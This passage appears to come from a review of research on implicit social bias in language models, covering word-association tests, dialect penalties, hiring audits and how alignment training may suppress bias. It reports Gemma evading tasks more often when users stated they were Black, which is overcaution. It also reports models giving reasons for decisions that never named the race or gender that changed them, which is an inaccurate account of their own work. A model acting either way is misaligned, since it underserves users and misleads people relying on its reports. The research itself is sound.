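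| Topic | Options in the prompt | Eight models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone and pleasantness | "dark" or "light" | .78 | 1.00 |
| Race and pleasantness | "black" or "white" | .71 | 1.00 |
| Disability and pleasantness | "disabled" or "abled" | .63 | 1.00 |
| Age and pleasantness | "old" or "young" | .42 | .68 |
| Gender and career | names such as "Julia" or "Ben" | .36 | .76 |
| Gender and science | words such as "daughter" or "son" | .30 | .68 |
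| Race and pleasantness | surnames such as "Johnson" or "Miller" | -.03 | .00 |
| Sexual orientation and pleasantness | "gay" or "straight" | -.12 | -.13 |

Larger models tended to score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus averaged .41 across all topics, and the smallest model, a version of Meta's Llama 2, averaged .03. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may erase information from small models that large ones retain. A small model may also be bad at sorting words, in which case we could learn nothing about its fairness from a neutral score.

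Some individual results are unstable. On Arab surnames, GPT-4 scored .56 in a pilot study, -1 in the first large run and .21 when the researchers reworded the prompt. The broad pattern has been more stable. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released while Bai and colleagues were preparing the paper, scored much like GPT-4. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* applied the method to seven models, including Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with words about topics such as morality, knowledge and crime, and found bias against transgender people in both English and Spanish.

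### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task for each stereotype to test whether the associations affect what a model chooses. The model invents short profiles of two people, then assigns them to two roles. In the hiring task, it recommends one applicant for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. In another, two preschoolers, one Black and one White, enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful".

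A score of .5 on this test is neutral, meaning that half the decisions follow the stereotype. The average in the first large run was .65. The models refused about 20 percent of the decisions but, according to the paper, none of the word lists. They refused most often when a decision involved crimes or weapons. GPT-4 answered some of those prompts, and in one case guessed that a Black teenager was holding a grenade and a White teenager a bottle.

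The bias often enters before the decision. In one answer, GPT-4 invented profiles of Daniel and Julia, giving him corporate experience and her an interest in home management. It then used these backgrounds to recommend Daniel for a workshop on "professional" matters and Julia for one on "home." The recommendations would seem sensible to anyone who saw only the profiles.

Language models also show more bias when comparing two people than when judging one. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a single candidate and asked for a yes or no, it usually said yes, whoever the candidate was. It was most reluctant to give an unfavorable role to someone from the more privileged group, saying yes 59 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for someone from the marginalized group. On studying science, GPT-4 went against the stereotype, saying yes for women 91 percent of the time and for men only 18 percent.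 An employer who has a model rate applicants one by one might therefore see less of the bias than one who has it choose between them.

To connect associations with decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. It paired the words, wrote the profiles and then decided. From 617 of these runs they estimated that

log odds of a biased decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

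The odds are the chance of a biased decision divided by the chance of an unbiased one. Since e^0.986 = 2.68, each additional unit of association bias multiplies the odds by 2.68. The equation gives a 61 percent chance of a biased decision when the association score is 0 and an 81 percent chance when it is 1. So GPT-4's decision was more likely than not to follow the stereotype even when it had paired the words evenly. Scores from OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions much less well.

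The design makes a link between association scores and decisions easy to find. When GPT-4 decides who should run the wedding workshop, its context already contains its own list with "wedding" next to "Julia", and it may simply stay consistent with that list. Bai and colleagues reasonably put the tasks together so that they could match each association score with a decision from the same run, but this means that the figure of 2.68 doesn't measure how well the test would predict a decision made in a separate conversation. The two tasks also share names and topics, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. In people, too, IAT scores predict behavior best when the test and the behavior closely match.

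The results for surnames raise further doubts about using association scores as an early warning of biased decisions. On average, the models showed no association bias for Black, Hispanic or Asian surnames, yet their hiring decisions about these groups were among the most biased, with average scores of .72, .74 and .78. The comparison isn't exact, because some versions of the hiring task identified applicants by their accents instead of their names.

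### Bias or knowledge of words

The word-association prompt looks like a puzzle with an intended solution. It contains a woman's name (Julia), a man's name, and a list that divides neatly into family words and office words. It also prohibits any other text, so a model with no view about Julia cannot indicate that. The model may be producing the pairing it infers the user wants.

The surname results suggest that models do treat the list as a puzzle. Claude 3 Opus averaged close to zero on Black and White surnames, but its scores varied so much over 50 runs that most must have been near 1 or -1. It was apparently giving all the pleasant words to one surname and all the unpleasant words to the other, and which surname got the pleasant words varied from run to run. In one answer that Bai and colleagues reproduce, "Kim" gets "pleasant", "great", "love" and "wonderful", while "Fraser" gets "terrible",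 "awful" and "hate". Since a perfectly sorted list isn't a sign of strong feeling, the evidence of an association comes from a model sorting the same way every time, as GPT-4 did with "black" and "white".

Unlike an IAT, which has correct answers and reveals people's associations through slow responses, the Word Association Test has no correct answers, and the model writes its associations out. In this respect the test resembles Patricia Devine's first study, in which students listed the cultural stereotype of Black people whether or not they believed it. A high score may likewise show only that the model has learned the stereotype.

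Bai and colleagues reworded the instructions, shuffled the words and replaced them with synonyms, and most of the strong results remained. A quirk of phrasing therefore can't explain those results, but every version was still recognizably the same task. When they told GPT-4 to treat people of every background equally, its average score fell from .40 to .24. The score thus depends partly on what the user appears to want, although a good deal of bias persisted despite the instruction.

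A task with right answers deals better with this objection. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, gave models one word at a time with two pairs of categories to choose from. For "salary", the options might be "male and career" or "female and family", and the correct answer is the pair that includes "career". In the other condition, the options are "male and family" or "female and career", so the correct answer goes against the stereotype. If a model makes more mistakes in this condition, compliance with the prompt doesn't explain them, because the task gives the model no reason to produce a stereotype.

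Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate when the correct answer went against gender stereotypes about careers, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 words. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, which is indistinguishable from zero. On gender and science, all three differences were 2 points or less. So an association can interfere with a model's work even when nobody has asked for it, but not in every model. GPT-5 may have no such association, or the task may be so easy for it that the association causes no mistakes. Cohen and Kincaid tested only gender, so their results don't show whether the associations behind the much higher scores on race and disability also interfere.

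Knowing what words mean can also produce a high score without any prejudice. In one of the disability tests, a model wrote "disabled" after "bomb", a normal pairing because a disabled bomb is one that has been defused. Other associations reflect facts about the world. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog, a contributor who signs as Jessica points out that we probably want a model to associate yoga more with women than with men, since more women do yoga. She is also not surprised that someone can find prompts that reveal unwelcome associations in a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Because the size of the effect depends on which prompts the researchers choose, she would rather test tasks people are likely to use models for, such as ranking résumés.

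In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied a youth variety of Dutch with many words from Surinamese, Moroccan and Caribbean languages. They gave an IAT to Dutch speakers and the Word Association Test to language models. Both groups linked Straattaal words with people who have a migration background, as they also did on direct ratings. Larger and newer models made the link more strongly. But Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant communities, so a model that knows more about Dutch should score higher. The results for larger models in Bai and colleagues' study could also reflect greater knowledge.

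Bai and colleagues respond to the charge that a model is merely describing the world by saying that their decision tasks concern what people should do. More men than women work as managers, but that is no reason to recommend Ben over Julia for a management workshop. This is a good answer for the decision tasks, but not for the word lists, where the model only picks a word. Bai and colleagues also say that they wouldn't necessarily want a model to score zero, because a model that hadn't learned about stereotypes couldn't recognize them in other people's writing. They recommend using the test to find areas that need further investigation.

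The results on race may partly reflect color associations, because Bai and colleagues replaced the photographs of faces in the original IAT with the words "black" and "white". English speakers have long used black for grief and guilt and white for innocence. In the weapon test, a model paired "black" with "revolver" and "rifle" but also with "wallet", and "white" with "ice cream", which is roughly how a person would match the objects to colors. In the skin-tone test, which has the highest average score in the table, the model chooses between "light" and "dark" with no mention of skin. A model that pairs "dark" with "grief" and "tragic" may just be following ordinary English usage. Research on models' internal states, described in a later section, suggests that aligned models often treat "black" as a color in prompts like these.

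The color objection weakens the paper's most striking numbers more than its general finding. Race scores fall to zero when the prompt uses surnames, as we would expect if the color meaning fully explained them, but surnames are a weak test because many White Americans are also called Johnson or Turner. The results of the decision tasks are harder to explain this way, since those tasks refer to children, teenagers and dancers. Some of the gender, age and disability scores are also high, and color has nothing to do with those.

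Bai and colleagues accept that their test is not an IAT for machines. Without response times, they say, it isn't clear how to compare its scores with people's. So GPT-4's score of 1.00 on race doesn't mean it is more prejudiced than the average visitor to Project Implicit.

### Hints instead of labels

A newer test, *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), lets models decline to choose. It adapts the benchmark on which GPT-4 had often answered "not enough info". In one story from the original benchmark, an old man and a younger man chat in a park about a party they both attended, and one tries to help the other remember it. The model is asked which of them has trouble remembering things. There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". In the adapted version, the old man becomes Person A, who has wrinkles, and the younger man becomes Person B, who has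 smooth skin.

The researchers took 140 hints from a database of common-sense associations and asked 110 people which group each suggested. They kept 60, covering age, gender, region, religion, caste and social class. They dropped race because people didn't agree enough on any of the hints for it. They also removed stories in which a hint could bear directly on the answer, such as a question about who walks faster when the hint was about walking.

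The bias score combines how often a model guesses with which way its guesses go:

bias = share of questions on which it guesses × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that guesses on 80 percent of the questions and follows the stereotype in 75 percent of its guesses scores .80 × .50 = .40. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0.

| Model | "Unknown" with labels | "Unknown" with hints | Bias with labels | Bias with hints |
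|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 87% | 27% | .05 | .31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | .02 | .10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | .06 | .03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | .12 | .09 |

All eight open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, had a higher bias score with hints than with labels. The three commercial models also guessed more often with hints, but their guesses were much less one-sided, and two of them had slightly lower bias scores with hints than with labels. Vedula and colleagues tested these three on only 600 questions, so small differences between them may not mean much.

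The table suggests that labels mainly affect whether a model guesses. With labels, the open-weight models guessed on about 13 percent of the questions and had an average bias score of .05. Dividing the bias score by the share of questions guessed gives about .38. With hints, they guessed on 73 percent and had a score of .31, which gives about .42. So when these models guess, they seem to follow the stereotype to a similar degree with labels or hints. This is a rough estimate from averages, and the labeled questions on which models guess may be unusual. But it fits the idea that a word like "Muslim" or "old" prompts a model to decline, without much changing the guesses it would otherwise make.

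When the hints were irrelevant facts, such as that Person A has a blue pen, the open-weight models answered "unknown" between 93 and 100 percent of the time, so confusion about the new format alone does not explain their guesses. A model might still have treated the wrinkles as relevant because the question mentioned them. When Vedula and colleagues added instructions to be fair and five worked examples, the open-weight models answered "unknown" 89 percent of the time and their average bias fell to .06. So part of the original gap probably arose because the models treated the hint as relevant when it was meant to be irrelevant.

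Caste had the highest bias score with hints, at .60. The worked examples reduced it only to .23, while the scores for gender, region, religion and class all fell to .04 or less. Several models were also biased about caste when the question stated it openly. Developers may have paid less attention to caste than to gender, which had the lowest scores with hints.

### When the direct answers are biased too

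In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) take the layered picture furthest, concluding that alignment training suppresses bias on tasks that look like bias tests but leaves the associations intact. The team, from the company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, in tasks that ranged from open decisions between groups to filling in blanks. In their opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee, but picks the Brahmin when it has to fill in who "was considered pure and sacred". Brahmins are at the top of the Indian caste system, and Chamars belong to a group that others once treated as untouchable.

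Their own figures don't show such a clear division, since the models' direct answers were more stereotyped than their indirect ones. On direct decisions, the models refused 16 percent of the prompts on average but chose the stereotyped option 98 percent of the time when they answered. On sentence completion, an indirect task, they refused about 10 percent and gave stereotyped answers 82 percent of the time.

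The contrast is greatest for GPT-5.4-mini, which Kumar and colleagues use as their leading example of the gap between tasks:

| Task | Refused | Stereotyped, among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions between groups (direct) | 22.9% | 100% |
| Sentence completion (indirect) | 1.6% | 57.4% |

Even if we count every refusal as unbiased, up to 77 percent of the model's responses to the decision prompts were stereotyped, compared with about 56 percent on sentence completion. The difference is large, but in the opposite direction from the one the layered picture predicts.

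Another task that Kumar and colleagues class as explicit gave nearly opposite results. When models had to say which of two statements about different groups was more plausible, their answers were close to neutral on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped statement only 16 percent of the time. The scores are also hard to compare across tasks because the rate expected by chance differs. A model that picks at random between two groups will match the stereotype about half the time, but one that fills a blank at random from a list of four castes will match it less often.

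The fill-in-the-blank task gives the clearest evidence that models refuse selectively, because only the description changes between prompts. For caste, models refused 8.7 percent of the prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", and 1.0 percent of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6 and 3.4 percent. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group for both kinds of description. A model that refuses to call a Chamar polluted but readily calls a Brahmin pure still reproduces the caste ranking.

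## Decisions language models make about people

A stereotyped list of words does little harm by itself, but it matters more if the model that writes it also treats people unequally when it reads their job applications, loan files or medical notes. The layered picture predicts that it will, at least when nothing in the file prompts it to be careful. Audits support that prediction for people who write in African American English. When only a name or a pronoun indicates an applicant's race or gender, most of the recent audits find very little difference or a slight preference for women and minority applicants.

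### How a matched-pair audit works

Researchers can test whether employers discriminate by sending them applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's race or gender. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg got more calls than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

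The method suits language models even better, because researchers can give a model the same résumé under different names in separate conversations and compare its answers. An employer who received both versions would notice the duplication.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. When GPT-3.5 rated the unaltered applications from 1 to 5, White applicants got at least a 4 more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, but got a 5 less often. The estimates of these gaps were imprecise, and the gaps could reflect either bias or real differences between the applicants.

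The researchers changed names, pronouns and similar clues to make eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. When asked to identify each applicant's race and gender, the models usually gave the intended answer more than 90 percent of the time.

A matched pair tests only the detail that differs. All versions of an application had the same interview, so this audit could detect bias based on names but not a penalty for the way some applicants speak.

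### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for that kind of penalty. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to words like "lazy" and "intelligent" coming next. None of the prompts mentioned race. Since people who write differently often write about different things, the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and the results were similar.

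The older models GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English most strongly with five adjectives, including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the adjectives that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also associated the dialect only with negative adjectives, but when asked directly about African Americans, both produced only positive ones, such as "brilliant".

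The researchers then had the models match writers to jobs. The jobs they linked least with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a university degree. Those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, the models sentenced 27.7 percent of those who used African American English to death rather than life in prison, compared with 22.8 percent of those who used standard English.

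These percentages show that dialect alone can push a decision in a harmful direction. They don't estimate how often a model would cause an injustice, because courts don't convict people based on a tweet. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing couldn't adequately explain the results.

To see what alignment training does, they compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table gives the average favorability of the adjectives each model produced, on a scale from -2 to 2.

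| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging writers of African American English | -1.15 | -1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the change in the second is not. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hides racism on the surface and leaves it intact underneath. This comparison is some of the best evidence for the layered picture in models, though it covers only one pair of models, which may differ in ways other than the training.

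The same results could have a simpler explanation. The researchers point out that common sets of training examples contain nothing that teaches a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The training may therefore have changed how the model responds to the words "African American" without changing how it responds to "I be so happy". If so, the second response remained because nobody trained against it, and it is not necessarily a deeper attitude than the first.

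### Dialect in newer models

Newer models still show the dialect penalty found in that study. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short self-introductions in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about the writers. On average, the models were 31 percentage points less likely to call a writer hireable when the text was in African American English, and 18 points less likely to call the writer intelligent. Every model showed a gap on hireability.

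The largest gap, 77 points, was on whether the text sounded professional. That question is partly about style, and many people would call spellings like "gon'" unprofessional whoever wrote them. It is harder to excuse a model for judging someone less intelligent because of those spellings.

Comparing people directly can make the penalty larger. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), models rated the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The ratings favored standard English more when a model received both versions together, and even more when the prompt named the dialects. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

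The effect of naming the dialect may be consistent with Hofmann's finding that models judge people more favorably when race is explicit, although the two seem to contradict each other. Hofmann and his colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. Alignment training could easily make a model careful about named groups but not about named dialects.

They also trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared tweets side by side. Correcting a bias in one format may therefore not correct it in another.

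Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied how dialect and stated identity affect the way models answer users, rather than how models judge applicants. They asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no identity but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English (Singlish) or standard English. Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, but Gemma 3 12B often failed to complete the sentence, usually because it evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt.

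| What the prompt contained | Evasions, out of about 2,200 prompts |
|---|---|
| "I'm Black" | 630 |
| "I'm White" or "I'm Singaporean" | 424 on average |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Most of the drop in evasion with dialect prompts comes from leaving out the statement about identity. When neither prompt stated an identity, the model evaded slightly more often with African American English than with standard English, and only Singlish seems to have reduced evasion by itself. This weakens Haq and Saldías's description of dialect as a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety training. Gemma does appear sensitive to identity labels, especially "Black", which fits the idea that labels trigger caution. That caution made the service worse for the people it was presumably meant to protect.

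### Résumés with different names

Gaebler and colleagues found that eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral generally rated the matched teaching applications moderately higher for women than for men, and moderately higher for Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones. The results for GPT-3.5 were much the same when it was given only the résumés and when the researchers changed the employer to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

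In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they gave models a résumé, a simple task and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, always favoring Black over White candidates and women over men. With material from Meta's careers page, for example, the gap for one Mistral model grew from 2 points to 11. Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's text hardly changed the results for the three commercial models they retested.

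The models' explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Its explanations resemble the socially acceptable justifications described in Gaertner and Dovidio's theory of aversive racism, except that the influence ran in the opposite direction.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the conservative think tank Manhattan Institute, tested how 20 models choose between a man and a woman with different files. Rozado ran every comparison again with the genders swapped. In decisions that benefit the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. Ethnicity had an extremely small effect, which disappeared when names were the only sign of ethnicity.

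The models picked men for layoffs and evictions only 51.3 percent of the time, less often than we would expect if they simply rated women more highly. They may have learned to give women opportunities without rating them more highly in general. But the models also favored whichever candidate came first in the prompt, and that preference weakened in the unfavorable decisions too. Perhaps the files in those cases differed more clearly, so small preferences of any kind had less effect.

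Other audits find little bias in either direction. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an attempt to provoke bias in three current models by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. The effects of race and gender stayed very small. The same models did distinguish better candidates from worse ones, so their decisions depended on the content of the résumés.

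Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, used a method they call ICE-Guard to compare demographic clues with other irrelevant details. They measured how often a model's decision flips after a single change, across 11 models and ten areas including lending, hiring and medical care:

| What changed | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| A name or other demographic detail | 2.2% |
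| The prestige of a source or credential | 5.8% |
| Positive or negative phrasing of the same facts | 5.0% |

Changing only the punctuation or swapping one word for a synonym flipped about 5 percent of decisions, so the demographic figure is below the study's own noise level and the other two averages are barely above it. Prestige clearly mattered in finance, where 22.6 percent of decisions flipped. But one of those changes replaced a JP Morgan analyst with an amateur investor's blog, and a sensible person might also trust the two differently.

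Flip rates don't show which group the changes favor either. If 20 decisions in 1,000 flip, all 20 might go against Black applicants, or ten might go each way and cancel out. Basu and Chakraborty therefore provide evidence that names rarely change a decision, but not about which group benefits when they do.

### Where a reversed bias could come from

A model that only reproduced the associations in web text, or the hiring habits of employers, should penalize Black applicants. When a model favors them, something else must be affecting its decisions.

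Törnberg suspects that alignment training is the cause. In a second experiment, he inserted names into 211 short biographies and asked the same 19 models about the people in them. All 19 were more likely to call someone hireable when the biography had a Black name than when it had a White one, by 3 percentage points on average. The difference was nearly 8 points for Arab names. But 18 of the 19 were less likely to call the person self-disciplined when the name was Black, by 6 points on average.

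He argues that a worse score for Lakisha than for Emily is the kind of bias that developers and journalists look for, so training may overcorrect for it. A penalty for dialect is harder to spot, and few people check how models rate Lakisha on self-discipline. This would explain why the models favored Black names on hireability but penalized them on self-discipline, and penalized African American English on both.

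But most of the effects of names were small. Of 2,964 comparisons between a minority group and White people, 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The agreement among the 19 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were given the same biographies with names from the same lists, so a few unusual names could have moved them all in one direction.

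There are other possible causes:

- The instructions may encourage it. Karvonen and Marks told the models not to discriminate in every condition, and a model could take that as a request to help minority applicants. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gaebler and colleagues found the same direction without such an instruction.
- The model may have learned the preference before alignment. Rozado points out that much of the text used in pretraining comes from media, universities and Wikipedia, some of which favors correcting past disadvantages.
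- The model may draw an inference from the file. Someone who expects Black applicants to have faced more obstacles could reasonably be more impressed by the same achievements.

Törnberg tested no base models, so his explanation is an inference. A good test would be to give a model identical applications before and after alignment training. If the preference for minority names appeared only afterward, his account would be much stronger.

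If he is right, the training taught models to say the right thing when asked about race and also changed whom they recommend for a job. The negative associations would still be there, but an employer who saw only the hiring recommendations would not notice them.

### Whether associations predict decisions

Early evidence suggested that associations do not reliably predict decisions. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings with bias in hundreds of systems built on them, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. They found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. Bai and colleagues found stronger evidence of a link in GPT-4, but they used prompts that contained both the association task and the decision task.

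Newer audits show that a language model's stereotypes and its decisions can favor different groups. GPT-4 paired "black" with unpleasant words every time in one of Bai's tests. Yet Gaebler and colleagues audited eight models, including GPT-4, and found that they generally rated Black applicants higher than White ones. In Törnberg's study, the same models judged self-discipline and hireability from the same biographies. Someone who used the self-discipline judgments to predict hireability would have expected discrimination against Black applicants, but the models slightly preferred them.

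Models' associations with dialect match their decisions. Models that describe writers of African American English as less intelligent also rate them as less hireable. Associations may therefore predict decisions better where developers haven't trained against the unequal treatment. That would make associations less useful as a warning, because outsiders can't easily tell which decisions a developer has worked on.

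These comparisons don't establish whether models with stronger associations discriminate more. To find out, researchers would need to measure associations and discrimination in many models, using separate prompts for each but the same clues to identity. Even 19 models would be a small sample for estimating the correlation.

### Models that play members of a group

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied a different kind of decision, in which the model pretends to be a member of a group. First it invents a character, given only an attribute such as "female" or "Asian" and the general situation. Then it decides what the character does, for instance whether she evacuates before a possible flood. The researchers measured bias as

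gap = highest share choosing an action − lowest share choosing it

across the groups. When the authorities advised people not to join a protest, 99 of GPT-4o's 100 Asian characters obeyed and none of its Black characters did, so the gap was .99.

GPT-4o's characters differed significantly in 11 of 12 combinations of situation and type of identity. When the researchers asked it directly which kind of person had probably made a given choice, it answered "unknown" for every choice except joining the protest, which it attributed to a liberal every time. GPT-3, an older model, showed significant bias in all 12 direct tests but in only two of the simulations.

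Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have become better at hiding bias in what they say, but the direct question allows "unknown" as an answer, while the simulation requires the model to make up a person. For the flood scenario, the researchers even asked GPT-4o how likely the character would be to evacuate, so the model could write the stereotype into the character's description and then follow it. When they left out these descriptions, the differences by gender and race in that scenario disappeared.

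Some of the differences also reflect facts about people. The researchers found six predictions in the literature that they could check, such as that women evacuate more than men. The simulations matched the direction of all six, but the models exaggerated the differences. A market researcher who used GPT-4o to simulate customers could get a badly distorted picture of them, but that doesn't mean GPT-4o would treat real Asian and Black applicants differently.

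### Biases about groups that don't exist

In all these audits, the models could have learned about the groups from their training text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, removed that possibility by inventing the groups. A model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city and fills 40 jobs one at a time. Each job has four applicants, one from each invented group (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and the model is told after each choice whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

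The researchers measured how strongly the groups ended up in different kinds of work. With four kinds of job,

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

Entropy measures spread. If the Tufas' jobs are divided evenly among the four kinds, their entropy is 2 and they add nothing to the stratification score. If they all become janitors, their entropy is 0. A stratification score of 2 therefore means that each group does only one kind of work. Random hiring scored .25, since 40 jobs rarely divide evenly by chance. People who had played the same game scored .84, and the newest models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 1.83.

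A model that hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds tends to hire another Tufa the next time it needs a doctor, so it gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. The jobs each group ended up in usually changed from one run of the game to the next, which suggests that the models weren't following an existing stereotype. They changed least when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, which was also one of the most stratified cases, so the names or order of the applicants may have influenced its choices.

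This strategy makes sense given the goal, because nine out of ten hires succeed and a model gains very little by trying another group. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10 percent, the models generally spread the jobs more evenly. A bonus for variety worked better, leading most models to spread jobs more evenly than random hiring would. General appeals to fairness helped less.

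The game shows that unequal treatment of groups needn't come from any attitude toward them. A model that handled real applications for months and learned from the results could develop the same habit about graduates of one college or people from one town. An audit done before the model was used would not find that bias, because it wouldn't exist yet.

### How the audit affects the verdict

Audits disagree partly because their questions differ in format. In Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some minority applicants when ranking several requests together. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine.

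The researchers gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, files from each area under 40 different names. The models rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked files in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between a demographic group and its reference group was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

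In hiring, Black applicants got ratings about .05 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale, roughly half the advantage in the charity study. The rankings showed no penalty for Black applicants, and extra data let the researchers rule out one as large as the charity study's. The ranking tests in lending and medicine were less sensitive, so a penalty of that size is still possible there. The researchers found no difference by race or gender in the yes-or-no decisions, which are closest to what a bank does with a loan application.

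Ranking files that are identical except for one detail is an uninformative test of bias. When four files differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or a neighborhood, the models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. A tie could therefore mean that the model treats everyone equally, that it has recognized the test, or that identical files deserve the same rank.

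Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by mixing strong and weak files and balancing the names across them over many groups. Few of the models then wrote, unprompted, that they were taking a fairness test, and none of the rankings ended in a tie. The researchers still found no significant effect of race, so recognition of the test probably doesn't explain their results.

The order of the files affected decisions at least as much as any demographic detail did. Candidates gained about a tenth of a place by being listed first. In Rozado's audit, the first candidate received 57.2 percent of the favorable decisions, a slightly larger advantage than women had. If an auditor always listed the woman first, most models would appear to favor women even if they ignored gender.

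Averages can hide unequal treatment too. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a study of four million applications, which found that an AI hiring tool could pass an overall audit while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. The tool may not have been a language model, but the same problem could arise with one. If a model favored Black applicants for one job and penalized them equally for another, the average would show no difference.

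Even careful auditors can accidentally create the appearance of bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the hiring files, Black applicants seemed to lose .32 points relative to White applicants because the two groups had different applications. On the same applications, the difference was .01.

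## Models before and after alignment training, and what they represent inside

An audit of a finished model can't show what alignment training did to it. If GPT-4 pairs "black" with "awful", the training may have left an existing association unchanged or strengthened it. To find out, researchers can give the same prompts to a base model and to the aligned version its developers made from it. They can also read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs.

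### Removal, suppression and non-recognition

Suppose a base model has learned from web text to link Black people with crime. Alignment training could affect the link in at least three ways:

- Removal: the training weakens the link until nothing is left of it.
- Suppression: the link survives, but the model learns to block its expression.
- Non-recognition: the model learns to be careful about race, but doesn't always recognize that a prompt concerns race. Where it doesn't, the link works as it did before.

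People differ in similar ways. One person may suppress an insult, while another uses an old expression without knowing that it began as an insult. The second person isn't suppressing anything, and will probably stop using the expression once a friend explains where it came from.

| | Removal | Suppression | Non-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias on indirect tests | None | Wherever the block fails | Wherever the group isn't obvious |
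| Inside the model | No link between group and trait | The link, and signs that the model has registered the group | The link, but few signs that the model has registered the group |
| Effect of making the group more obvious | None | Little change, or more bias | Less bias |

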